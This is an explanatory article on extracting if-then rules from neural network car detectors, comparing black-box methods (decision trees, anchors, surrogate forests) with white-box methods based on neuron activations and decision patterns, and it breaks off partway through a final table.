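# Black-Box and White-Box Rule Extraction for Testing Neural Network Detectors

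## Testing a learned detector and turning the results into rules

Rule extraction methods describe a neural network's behaviour in short if-then statements that a person can read and check. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first such method to 1988. Most are designed to reproduce a network's answers, but engineers can also use rules to summarise test results. They run the network on many test cases, mark each case as a success or a failure, and let an algorithm learn rules that separate the two. For a network that detects cars in camera images, one rule might be "if the other car is more than 11 metres away, expect a correct detection".

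Black-box methods learn these rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. White-box methods also use its weights or activations (the numbers its neurons output for a given image). This requires more access and more work, so it is justified only if it produces better rules. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, compared the two approaches on a car detector for autonomous driving.

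### Why a list of failures is not enough

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) defines a component as a self-contained piece of a larger system with well-defined inputs and outputs, such as the part of a car's software that turns a distance estimate into a throttle signal. When a programmer writes a component by hand, someone else can read the code and sometimes prove what it does. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the conditions under which the result works.

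Those conditions are very useful to engineers, as an example from Vin and colleagues shows. An emergency braking system has three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front has at least a certain width, and the laser's manufacturer does so if the air is free of rain and snow. The third sensor is a learned camera system, which the engineers expect to work well but which has no guaranteed accuracy under any conditions. The software takes the median of the three readings. Whenever the radar and the laser are both within their error bound, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. So the engineers can cover that case with a proof and use their limited simulations on the others.

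A camera system of this kind usually contains an object detector, a network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles (bounding boxes), each with a label such as "car". The detector can miss an object or report one that is not there. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that detectors can miss a pedestrian or a worker without any warning. Testers therefore need images for which they already know the right answer, the ground truth.

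Suppose a test on 2,000 images leaves an engineer with 600 failures. Each image combines several conditions, so a single failure doesn't show which of them caused it. If the detector missed a nearby grey bus in the rain at seven in the morning, the cause might be the colour, the vehicle type, the distance, the weather, the light or some mixture. Counting how often each condition appears among the failures doesn't settle this either, because the engineer also needs to know how often it appears in the whole test set. If it rains in 80% of the failures and in 80% of all the test images, the detector fails no more often in rain than in dry weather.

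One way to find the cause of a failure is to vary the scene that produced it. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) write the failed scene as a program, then change some aspects while holding others fixed until the root cause is clear. This works, but it handles only one failure at a time. Another method highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output, but Kim and colleagues object that a person must still judge how those pixels relate to the scene. They want an explanation that covers the whole population of images, such as whether the detector generally misses cars of a certain model or colour, or cars on a particular region of the road.

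### The testing chain

To answer that, a tester has to know each scene's properties as well as its pixels, and the easiest way to know them is to choose them. Kim and colleagues do so with Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes and other physical environments. Fremont and colleagues define a scene as a configuration of objects in space together with their features. A Scenic program describes a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes, and running the program draws scenes from it at random. The distribution needs structure because naive random sampling produces unrealistic scenes. If a dozen cars are placed uniformly at random, for example, some of them will face sideways or overlap.

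One Scenic program by Kim and colleagues describes a car that intrudes illegally on a striped traffic island. It draws the time of day uniformly between 6:00 and 18:00. It puts the "ego" car, which carries the camera, at fixed coordinates on the map, and the other car at a random visible spot on the island, turned up to 90 degrees either way from the ego car's heading. The other car must be entirely in view, in the right half of the view, and 5 to 20 metres away. Scenic chooses anything the program leaves open uniformly from the available values, which include 14 kinds of weather, 14 car models and any mixture of red, green and blue for the paint.

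Each draw gives a feature vector, a list of values for the semantic features of the scene, meaning the properties that a person can name. A simulator turns the vector into an image. Kim and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with images of 1920 by 1200 pixels. The image goes to the detector, in their case SqueezeDet, a convolutional network for autonomous cars that they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game. An evaluation step compares the detector's boxes with the true ones and labels the image "correct" or "incorrect". In symbols, if *g* is the simulator, *h* the detector and *e* the evaluation, a feature vector *f* gets the label

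*e*(*h*(*g*(*f*))).

The last step is to attach this label to *f* and set the image aside. This leaves a table with one row per scene, columns for features such as the hour, weather, model and distance, and a final column for the label. For each of four driving scenarios, Kim and colleagues made 950 rows for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. A learned rule can then be added to the Scenic program as an extra requirement, and the revised program generates new images for checking the rule.

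The chain's limits carry over to every rule it produces. Its frequencies apply only to the scenes the program draws, so if the detector succeeds on 65% of the images, that figure depends on the program's uniform distributions and fixed camera and doesn't estimate performance on real roads. The feature vector is also incomplete. Grand Theft Auto V sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera although the program contained none, and SqueezeDet often reported them as cars. The game provides no feature that records these pedestrians, so two scenes with the same vector could get different labels, and no rule could tell them apart. Kim and colleagues planned to move to a simulator with deterministic control, such as CARLA. Scenic now has interfaces to CARLA and other driving simulators, according to *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as open source. *VAST*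 (2026), a toolchain for validating driving software, adopts Scenic as the most suitable mature language of its kind.

### When an image counts as correct

Much depends on the label "correct", which is looser than it sounds. Kim and colleagues first match boxes, counting a predicted box as a hit if its overlap with a true box is greater than 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This threshold is fairly strict, since a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.5 and fails.

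For each image they then count the true positives *TP* (cars with a matching box), the false positives *FP* (boxes that match no car, or that duplicate a match) and the false negatives *FN* (cars without a matching box). The precision of the detector on that image is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*) and its recall is *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

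The image gets the label "correct" if F1 is greater than 0.8.

If a detector finds three of the four cars in a scene and reports no false boxes, F1 is 6/7, or 0.857, and the image counts as correct despite the missed car. If it finds only two, F1 is 4/6, or 0.667, and the image counts as incorrect. In a scene with three cars, finding two with no false boxes gives an F1 of exactly 0.8, which is not greater than the threshold, so a single missed car makes the image incorrect. If the detector finds all three but adds one false box, F1 is 6/7 and the image still counts as correct. With one or two cars, any error makes the image incorrect.

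So the label "correct" requires a perfect result in a sparse scene but allows up to one error in a scene with four cars. F1 also treats all cars alike, so it is the same whether the detector misses a car parked far off or one cutting into the lane ahead. A rule that very reliably predicts "correct" in a four-car scenario therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will find every car.

### What makes a rule good

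A rule, for present purposes, is a conjunction of conditions followed by an outcome: if condition 1 and condition 2 and condition 3 hold, then expect this label. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that extraction methods typically keep to conjunctions, although rules could in principle also contain "or" and "not". For the traffic-island scenario, Kim and colleagues obtained a rule for correct detection with just one condition, that the other car's x coordinate be at least −198.1. Because the camera never moves, this amounts to the car being more than 11 metres away. (One might have guessed the opposite, that near cars are easier.)

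Kim and colleagues describe their rules as sufficient conditions, but in practice a rule holds only most of the time, so one has to measure how often. In an invented example, a detector is correct on 130 of 200 test images. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the outcome (here, correct detection), is 65%. Suppose 100 images satisfy the rule "more than 11 metres away" and the detector is correct on 90 of them. The rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that have the outcome, here 90 out of 100. Its recall is the share of cases with the outcome that satisfy it, here 90 out of 130. F1 combines precision and recall as it did for boxes, but here it scores a rule over many images rather than a detector on one image.

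| Rule | Predicted label | Images satisfying it | Of these, with the label | Precision | Base rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 11 m away | correct | 100 | 90 | 90% | 65% | 69% | 0.78 |
| Any scene at all | correct | 200 | 130 | 65% | 65% | 100% | 0.79 |
| More than 19 m away, at noon | correct | 5 | 5 | 100% | 65% | 4% | 0.07 |
| 11 m away or less | incorrect | 100 | 60 | 60% | 35% | 86% | 0.71 |

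The empty rule, "any scene at all", has a slightly higher F1 than the useful one. When most cases have the outcome anyway, a rule can score well on F1 without containing any information, and only comparing its precision with the base rate shows this. The same comparison shows that the last rule in the table is informative. Its precision of 60% is low next to 90%, but incorrect detections make up only 35% of the images, so they are far more common in the region the rule picks out.

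High precision can arise by chance when a rule covers few images. Five correct images out of five is a perfect score, but if the true rate for such scenes were no better than the base rate, a run of five would still occur about one time in nine. An algorithm that tries hundreds of candidate rules will find many such runs. Kim and colleagues select the rule with the highest precision on test data, breaking ties by coverage (the number of feature vectors that satisfy the rule) and then by the smallest number of features. Because coverage matters only when precision is equal, their procedure tends to favour narrow rules, so the recall of any rule they report is worth checking.

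### Black box and white box

The distinction between learning from a network's behaviour and learning from its internals is older than deep learning. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) borrows "black-box" from software testing, where it means access to inputs and outputs only. The usual terms in rule extraction come from a taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). A "pedagogical" method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from examples of what it does. A "decompositional" method extracts rules for individual neurons, then chains them into rules from input to output. The taxonomy also includes hybrid, or "eclectic", methods. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define these as methods that examine the network's units but extract rules relating inputs directly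 to outputs.

The white-box method of Kim and colleagues is closest to the eclectic class. Its final rules refer to conditions such as distance and weather rather than to neurons, so a person can read them directly. In contrast, *ERIC*, by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, extracts rules whose conditions are the activations of a convolutional network's kernels (its learned image filters). A person then has to name each kernel by looking at the images that activate it most.

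Even "eclectic" fits only loosely, though. The classical methods aim for fidelity, the agreement between the rules' predictions and the network's output. The rules of Kim and colleagues instead predict whether that output is right, and their conditions describe the scene the image shows rather than the pixels the network takes as input.

Kim and colleagues use the same feature vectors and the same learners, decision trees and anchors (rules grown around a single example), in both the black-box and white-box settings. In the white-box setting they change only the labels, splitting "correct" and "incorrect" according to which neurons are on. The black-box method could therefore have produced every rule that the white-box method can produce. Neuron activations add no new kind of condition, so any gain has to come from guiding the learner towards a better rule among those it could already produce.

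Using the activations could well help, because they carry far more information than a label's one bit per image, and a learner with only 950 examples may need it. But the activations also respond to stray pedestrians and anything else in the image that the feature vector omits, so grouping images by their activations may also produce groups that no condition on the scene features can describe.

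## The case for rules built from inputs and outputs alone

A tester wants to know when the detector works, and its behaviour on known scenes shows this directly. The label *e*(*h*(*g*(*f*))) depends on the detector *h* only through the boxes it returns. If two detectors return the same boxes for every image, the same rules are true of both, even if their neurons differ. On this view, activations are at best indirect evidence of something the tester can measure anyway. If 950 labelled scenes are too few to find a good rule, the simulator can produce another 950, and each new label is evidence about the outcome itself.

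The method also works with other detectors. An engineer who replaces SqueezeDet with a newer network runs the same scenes through it, updates the labels and reruns the learner. The old rules may no longer hold, but the new ones still refer to distances, hours and car models, so the engineer can compare the two sets. A statement about particular neurons has no counterpart in another network, and Kim and colleagues had to study SqueezeDet's layers before choosing which neurons to use. Petsiuk and colleagues likewise say that D-RISE, their black-box method of highlighting the pixels behind a detection, is easy to apply to different types of detector.

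Sometimes a tester has only inputs and outputs to work with. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) discuss explaining a model that others built, when the internals and training data are generally unknown and only the model's decisions can be observed. One of their examples is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending whose workings the company Northpointe keeps secret. Journalists at ProPublica nevertheless showed that, among people who did not reoffend, the score rated black people as high risk twice as often as white people. A carmaker whose supplier won't disclose a detector's weights is in a similar position, though it can run the detector on as many test scenes as it likes.

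Rules about behaviour can also expose a problem in the tests. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learned such rules for an aircraft autopilot that should reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. One rule predicts failure if the pitch control stays at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, the plane needs enough throttle and a nose that doesn't point down to climb. The rule therefore identified unreasonable test inputs rather than a fault in the autopilot, and the researchers could establish this from the handbook without examining the autopilot's design.

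### Learning a tree from the table

Kim and colleagues learned their decision trees with rpart, a package for the statistics language R. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) describes the method. Rpart starts with all the rows in one group and finds the single feature that best splits them in two, such as distance with a cut at 11 metres. It then splits each new group the same way until the groups reach a minimum size or no split brings an improvement.

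To compare splits, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group is. By default rpart uses the Gini index. If a share *p* of the images in a group is correct, the index is

*I* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is the chance that two images picked at random from the group (putting the first one back) have different labels. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and 0.5 for an even mixture. Splitting a group *A* into *L* and *R* reduces the impurity by

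Δ*I* = *P*(*A*)*I*(*A*) − *P*(*L*)*I*(*L*) − *P*(*R*)*I*(*R*),

where *P* is the share of all images that a group contains. The learner takes the split with the largest reduction.

In the earlier invented example, the detector was correct on 130 of 200 images, so the initial impurity is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. A cut at 11 metres produces a far group that is 90% correct, with an impurity of 0.18, and a near group that is 40% correct, with an impurity of 0.48. Each group has half the images, so the reduction is 0.455 − 0.09 − 0.24 = 0.125. Suppose a split by weather would give 100 dry images with 70 correct and 100 wet images with 60 correct. That would reduce the impurity by only 0.005, so the learner splits on distance.

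Therneau and Atkinson show that counting wrong guesses fails as a way to choose splits when one label dominates. In the fourth scenario of Kim and colleagues, where a car switches abruptly into the ego car's lane, SqueezeDet was correct on 89.6% of the images. Suppose a split separates out 26% of these images, of which only 60% are correct, and leaves a remainder that is entirely correct. This split would be useful to an engineer because it isolates all the errors. It leaves the number of wrong guesses unchanged, because the best single guess is still "correct" on both sides, but it lowers the Gini index by a third.

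Once the tree is complete, each path from its root to a leaf (a final group) gives a rule. Guidotti and colleagues explain that the conditions along the path, joined by "and", form the "if" part, and the leaf's label is the outcome. In the second scenario of Kim and colleagues, one car partly hides another at a T-junction. Their rule for correct detection requires an hour of 7:30 or later, any weather except "neutral", a first car at least 11.3 metres away, and one of eight models for that car. Their rule for incorrect detection has the same conditions on hour and weather, but requires the first car to be nearer than 11.3 metres. The two rules look like paths through one tree that split at the distance condition.

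Uneven labels need an adjustment. When 89.6% of the images are correct, a tree may label nearly every leaf "correct" and so provide no rule for failures. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the labels different weights. In rpart, if label *i* makes up a share π<sub>*i*</sub> of the data and a mistake on it costs *L*<sub>*i*</sub>, the learner chooses splits as if the share were

π<sub>*i*</sub>*L*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> π<sub>*j*</sub>*L*<sub>*j*</sub>.

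Weighting failures 8.6 times as heavily as correct detections would balance the labels in the fourth scenario. A leaf would then be labelled "incorrect" if failures made up more than 10.4% of its images, which is their base rate. This suits a search for conditions in which failures are unusually common. However, most of the images in such a leaf may still be correct detections, so the tester has to calculate the rule's precision from the unweighted counts.

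A tree grown until no useful splits remain will also fit chance patterns in the data. For example, the table has three colour values for each car, so a four-car scene has twelve columns that may have nothing to do with detection. Therneau and Atkinson recommend pruning the tree by adding a fixed penalty α for each leaf and keeping the subtree with the lowest total of errors and penalties. To set α, they divide the data into, say, ten parts, grow trees on nine of them and measure the errors on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. In simulations, this method was very reliable at removing features that were pure noise.

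### Querying the network for more examples

Even a well-pruned tree has less data for each split as it grows. After three even splits, 950 rows leave about 119 in each group for choosing the next condition. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, addressed this problem in the mid-1990s with an algorithm called TREPAN. When a branch has few examples, TREPAN generates more that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and uses the trained network to label them. In the paper's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before every split.

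TREPAN also grows the tree where this should help most. It expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. Craven and Shavlik tested it on four datasets, on which its trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases. For predicting heart disease, the network's accuracy was 84.5% and TREPAN's was 81.8%, while C4.5, a standard tree learner that used only the original training data, reached 71.0%. Outputs alone were thus enough to recover most of what these networks had learned. The algorithm makes no demands on a network's architecture or training, and Craven and Shavlik note that it would work equally well on a model that isn't a network at all.

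Craven and Shavlik's networks were small and took the same features as the tree, so each query took almost no computation. For a camera detector, every query means rendering a scene and comparing the detector's boxes with the true ones. Scenic could generate the scenes, since adding a path's conditions to the program produces more examples for that branch. But a full tree of 15 splits, the largest that Craven and Shavlik allowed, would need about 11,000 images in addition to 950 training images if no image were used for more than one split. By comparison, Kim and colleagues made 1,900 images per scenario for training and testing combined.

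### Growing a rule around one example

A decision tree describes the whole table. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) instead start from a single example and look for the part of it that was enough to produce the model's output. They use the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a model classifies as positive. The words "not" and "bad" form an anchor if the model still predicts "positive" for nearly all similar sentences that contain both.

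To make this exact, let *m* be the model, *x* the example and *D* a distribution of altered versions of *x*. For data in a table, Ribeiro and colleagues alter an example by fixing the values that the rule mentions and taking the rest of the row from elsewhere in the data. The precision of a rule *A* that *x* satisfies is then

prec(*A*) = Pr(*m*(*z*) = *m*(*x*)), for *z* drawn from *D* among the cases that satisfy *A*.

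The rule's coverage is the probability that a random *z* from *D* satisfies *A* at all. Computing the precision exactly would take far too many calls to the model, so the algorithm estimates it from samples and accepts a rule only if

Pr(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so they can be 95% confident that the output stays the same in at least 95% of the cases a rule covers. Among the rules that meet this standard, the algorithm prefers the one with the greatest coverage.

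The search builds the rule one condition at a time. Suppose the example is a scene with a grey bus 14 metres away, in the rain at nine in the morning, which the detector handled correctly. The search begins with the empty rule, whose precision is the base rate, say 65%. It then tries every single condition that fits the scene, such as "more than 11 metres away", "rain" or "bus". If distance gives the highest precision, the search keeps that condition and tries adding each of the others. It repeats this step until a rule passes the test. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the algorithm, describes how precision gradually rises and coverage falls as a general explanation turns into a specific one. A rule that lists every property of the scene always passes, but it covers almost no other scenes.

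At each step the algorithm has to find the most precise candidate with as few calls to the model as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play draws a case that satisfies the rule and checks whether the model's output stays the same. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In every round it samples from the leader, which is the candidate with the highest average so far, and from the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by no more than a tolerance ε, which they set to 0.1. It therefore uses few samples on poor candidates and most on those whose precision is close to the best. The full algorithm also carries ten rules forward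 at each step instead of one, because a search with a single rule can't undo a bad early choice.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three datasets, about incomes, reoffending and loans, with three types of model for each: logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Average precision on unseen cases was between 93.4% and 99.7% in all nine combinations, which supports the claim that a black-box method can work across architectures. Coverage varied much more. On average, an anchor applied to 28.6% of cases for one of the loan models, but to only 1.1% for the neural network that predicted reoffending.

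Anchors are narrowest for rare outcomes and for examples close to a model's decision boundary. For one man whom a model only just placed in the higher income group, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country. Narrow anchors matter for detectors because failures are the rarer label. Seldon, the company behind the open-source library Alibi, warns in the documentation for its version of anchors that the algorithm divides numerical features into preset ranges, and that sometimes no combination of these ranges reaches the required precision.

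### Choosing one rule from many

A tree gives global rules, since every scene the Scenic program can produce ends up in exactly one leaf. Anchors are local rules that can overlap, leave gaps and occasionally contradict each other. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that global rules tend to be either too crude or too complicated to read, and that purely local explanations don't add up to an account of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues also object that users can't tell where a simple global model is faithful. An engineer who wants to divide all the scenes into safer and riskier ones needs a tree, but an anchor may be enough for one who needs only a single condition to rely on.

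Kim and colleagues wanted one good rule per label, whichever method it came from. They ran the anchor search on training scenes until they had covered up to 50 for each label. To find the most general of the highly precise rules, they ranked the many candidates by precision, then coverage, then shortness. But coverage only breaks ties in this ranking, so a rule that is right on 10 of 11 images ranks above one that is right on 90 of 100. The anchor algorithm's order is better for this purpose because it sets a minimum precision and then searches for the broadest rule that meets it.

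Choosing the highest-scoring rule also inflates its measured precision. Suppose 50 candidate rules each cover 20 different test images and each has a true precision of 80%. The chance that at least one scores 95% or more is about 97%. Kim and colleagues appear to have chosen their rules and measured their precision on the same 950 test images, so some of the reported precision may be due to chance, especially for narrow rules. Measuring precision on a third set of images would remove the problem.

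### A forest in place of the detector

Kim and colleagues' use of anchors has a more serious weakness. The search has to run a model on thousands of altered scenes. Even if every sample agrees with a rule, it takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%. Confirming 100 anchors would therefore take 5,900 rendered images, plus those needed to choose between candidates. Kim and colleagues judged that running the simulator and detector for each sample would be very inefficient. Instead, they trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, to predict the label from the scene features, and ran the anchor search on the forest.

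The guarantee therefore covers the forest, not the detector. Suppose the forest predicts "correct" for 95% of the scenes that satisfy a rule, but its prediction differs from the detector's true label in 10% of those scenes. The rule's precision for the detector could then be as low as 85%. If the 10% error rate is instead measured over all scenes, the precision could be even lower, because the forest's errors may cluster where the rule applies. For a rule that covers 20% of all scenes, up to half of the forest's predictions there could be wrong.

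A forest also tends to make rules look more precise than they are. Suppose the detector is right on 80% of the scenes beyond 11 metres, and nothing in the feature vector distinguishes the other 20%, perhaps because stray pedestrians cause the errors. A well-trained forest predicts "correct" for all of these scenes, because that is the best prediction for each one. The anchor search then measures 100% precision for a rule whose precision for the detector is 80%. This may partly explain why the black-box anchors for correct detection scored only between 65.2% and 92.8% on the test images, short of the 95% target that Ribeiro and colleagues set.

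Altered scenes may be impossible. Kim and colleagues added the distance between the cars to the feature vector, although the cars' coordinates already determine it. If the search fixes the distance and takes the coordinates from another row, the two can contradict each other. A simulator could not render such a scene, but the forest will still return a label for it.

Kim and colleagues don't report the forest's accuracy. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing a surrogate's outputs with the original model's as a common check, and mentions doing this separately for each label when the labels are uneven. The separate comparison is necessary here because a forest that always predicted "correct" would match 89.6% of the labels in the fourth scenario. A good average also doesn't ensure that the surrogate is accurate in the cases that matter. In an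 experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a surrogate agreed with its target more closely far from the example it was meant to explain than near it. Most of the sampled points were far away, so the average score was a poor measure of agreement near the example.

Supporters of the black-box approach can reasonably reply that a rule's origin doesn't matter if the tester then checks the rule on the real detector. The forest only has to produce candidate rules. Kim and colleagues checked each of their failure rules by adding it to the Scenic program, rendering 500 new images and counting the failures. They settled on 500 because the failure rate had levelled off by then.

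Their black-box anchor for failures in the fourth scenario shows how useful this check can be. The anchor requires particular models for three of the cars and restricts three of their colour values. If Scenic draws models and colours uniformly, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies it, so the forest's training data very probably contained only the one from which the anchor grew. Finding 500 such scenes by chance would take some 90 million draws, but the revised program generates them directly. SqueezeDet failed on 57.3% of the new images (plus or minus about four percentage points), against a base rate of 10.4%. The rule was therefore informative, but much less precise than a 95% guarantee would suggest.

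Kim and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the rules about correct detection, which they scored only on the test set. The labels there come from the detector, so the forest can't distort the score, but choosing the best candidate still inflates it. Testing on fresh images also can't recover a good rule that the forest never suggested, and it only estimates how often a rule holds. Ruling out every exception would take a formal proof.

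Testers can also run the real system earlier, during the search. Jodat and colleagues use a surrogate's prediction only if the verdict would stay the same after allowing for the surrogate's error. Otherwise they run the system and use the result to improve the surrogate. The failure rules they learned had an average precision of 72% and recall of 88%, on control and network systems rather than cameras. For automated driving, *SimFusion* (2026) combines fast and slow simulators. On average, it found 1.6 times as many failures as testing with a surrogate and 2.1 times as many as using the slow simulator alone. An anchor search could work similarly, using the forest to discard weak candidates and the simulator to choose among the last few.

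## The case for using the network's internal activations

The label "correct" means that the detector's boxes were good enough, but a detector can succeed on two images for different reasons. It might find a distant car by day because the whole outline is visible, and a nearby car at night because the tail lights are bright. A learner that has only the labels must treat these images as one group. If the images activate different neurons, a learner that also has the activations can separate them and look for a rule for each.

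This helps because a rule is a conjunction. "Far and by day" describes the first group and "near and at night" describes the second. Any conjunction of such conditions that covers both groups also covers far cars at night and near cars by day, which the detector may miss. A decision tree could give each group its own leaf, but it needs a useful first split to separate them.

Take 200 invented scenes, 50 for each combination of near or far and day or night. The detector is correct on every far car by day and every near car at night, and fails on the rest. Splitting by distance leaves both halves 50% correct, and so does splitting by time. The Gini index stays at 0.5 either way, so the tree has no reason to split at all. Now suppose the activations separate the correct detections into "correct A" (far, day) and "correct B" (near, night). For more than two labels the Gini index is one minus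 the sum of the squared shares, which here is

1 − (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.625.

After a split by distance, the far scenes are half "correct A" and half "incorrect", and the near scenes are half "correct B" and half "incorrect". The index is 0.5 in each group, a reduction of 0.125. The tree therefore makes this split, and a second split by time separates the correct scenes from the incorrect ones. The final rules contain only distance and time, but the black-box learner could not find them by choosing one split at a time.

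A tester with access to the network's activations can also collect them with little extra computation, because the network computes them anyway for every image it processes. Rendering another 950 scenes to find better rules, by contrast, takes simulator time.

There is some evidence that such subgroups exist in real networks. Townsend and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated particular kernels in a road-scene classifier. Each kernel reacted to a set of similar images, and together these sets divided the output classes into subclasses with distinct characteristics. However, this preliminary finding was judged by eye, and the network was a classifier rather than a detector.

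### Decision patterns

Using activations in this way requires a precise description of what two images have in common inside a network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) provides one by analogy with ordinary software. A program with several "if" statements can return the same value by different paths, each with its own conditions. In a neural network, the counterpart of a path is a record of which neurons are on.

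Their definition is for ReLU neurons, which are very common. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on if its output is above zero and off if its output is zero. A decision pattern σ states which neurons in a chosen set are on and which are off, and leaves all other neurons free. An input *X* satisfies the pattern when

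σ(*X*) = ⋀<sub>*N* ∈ on(σ)</sub> *N*(*X*) > 0 ∧ ⋀<sub>*N* ∈ off(σ)</sub> *N*(*X*) = 0

is true. Here *N*(*X*) is the output of neuron *N* for input *X*, on(σ) and off(σ) are the neurons that the pattern requires to be on and off, and ⋀ joins all the conditions with "and".

A pattern is interesting when it guarantees something about the output. Let *F*(*X*) be the network's output and *P* a post-condition, such as "class 1 gets the highest score". The pattern is a property of the network with respect to *P* if σ(*X*) implies *P*(*F*(*X*)) for every *X*. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns, in which dropping any neuron would break the guarantee, because unnecessary conditions only exclude inputs that the guarantee could have covered. Like an anchor, such a pattern is a sufficient condition for an output, but it comes from the neurons rather than from sampled outputs.

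An input property uses a pattern that fixes the on or off state of certain neurons and of every earlier neuron that feeds into them. With these states fixed, each ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so each neuron in the pattern is a linear function of the input, and each on or off condition is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Such a region is easy to describe mathematically but often tiny, because a new input must match the state of every neuron in the pattern.

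A layer property fixes neuron states only within one inner layer and leaves the earlier neurons free. Two inputs that produce quite different states in the early layers can therefore satisfy the same pattern, provided they both lead to the states it fixes. Adding each possible combination of earlier states to the layer pattern gives a collection of input properties. The layer pattern covers every input that any of these properties covers, and it usually covers far more than any single one.

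Gopinath and colleagues found that patterns on internal neurons could cover far more inputs than properties defined on the inputs themselves. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten layers of ten neurons, their two input properties for the digit 5 covered one and two of the 60,000 training images, while a pattern on six neurons in the tenth layer covered 3,075. For the digit 3, their input properties covered two and 52 images, while a pattern on seven neurons in the ninth layer covered 3,402. In a collision-avoidance network for drones, a single pattern in the fifth layer contained 3,600 input properties.

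However, Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern from a layer too close to the output may match every input that produces that output. The pattern then adds no information beyond the output itself and no longer separates the different ways the network can reach that output.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Both effects are visible in the example network that Gopinath and colleagues use. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores:

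*N*<sub>1,1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*N*<sub>1,2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*N*<sub>2,1</sub> = ReLU(0.5*N*<sub>1,1</sub> − 0.2*N*<sub>1,2</sub>)

*N*<sub>2,2</sub> = ReLU(−0.5*N*<sub>1,1</sub> + 0.1*N*<sub>1,2</sub>)

*y*<sub>1</sub> = *N*<sub>2,1</sub> − *N*<sub>2,2</sub>

*y*<sub>2</sub> = −*N*<sub>2,1</sub> + *N*<sub>2,2</sub>

The network predicts class 1 if *y*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *y*<sub>2</sub>. The claim to check is that the pattern {*N*<sub>1,1</sub> on, *N*<sub>1,2</sub> off} guarantees class 1.

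When *N*<sub>1,1</sub> is on and *N*<sub>1,2</sub> is off, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> > 0 and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0, and *N*<sub>1,2</sub> contributes nothing to the next layer. The input to *N*<sub>2,1</sub> is therefore 0.5(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which is positive, so that neuron is on. The input to *N*<sub>2,2</sub> is −0.5(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which is negative, so that neuron is off. This gives *y*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *y*<sub>2</sub> = −0.5(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>). Since *y*<sub>1</sub> is positive and *y*<sub>2</sub> is negative, the network predicts class 1 for every input that satisfies the pattern. These inputs form a wedge covering a quarter of the plane.

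Nobody can find patterns by hand like this in a large network, so Gopinath and colleagues also learn them from data, using a decision tree whose features are the neurons' states. They illustrate this with the five inputs listed in the table, which has a column added for the state of *N*<sub>2,1</sub>.

| Input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | *N*<sub>1,1</sub> | *N*<sub>1,2</sub> | *N*<sub>2,1</sub> | Class 1? |
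|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | on | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | off | no |
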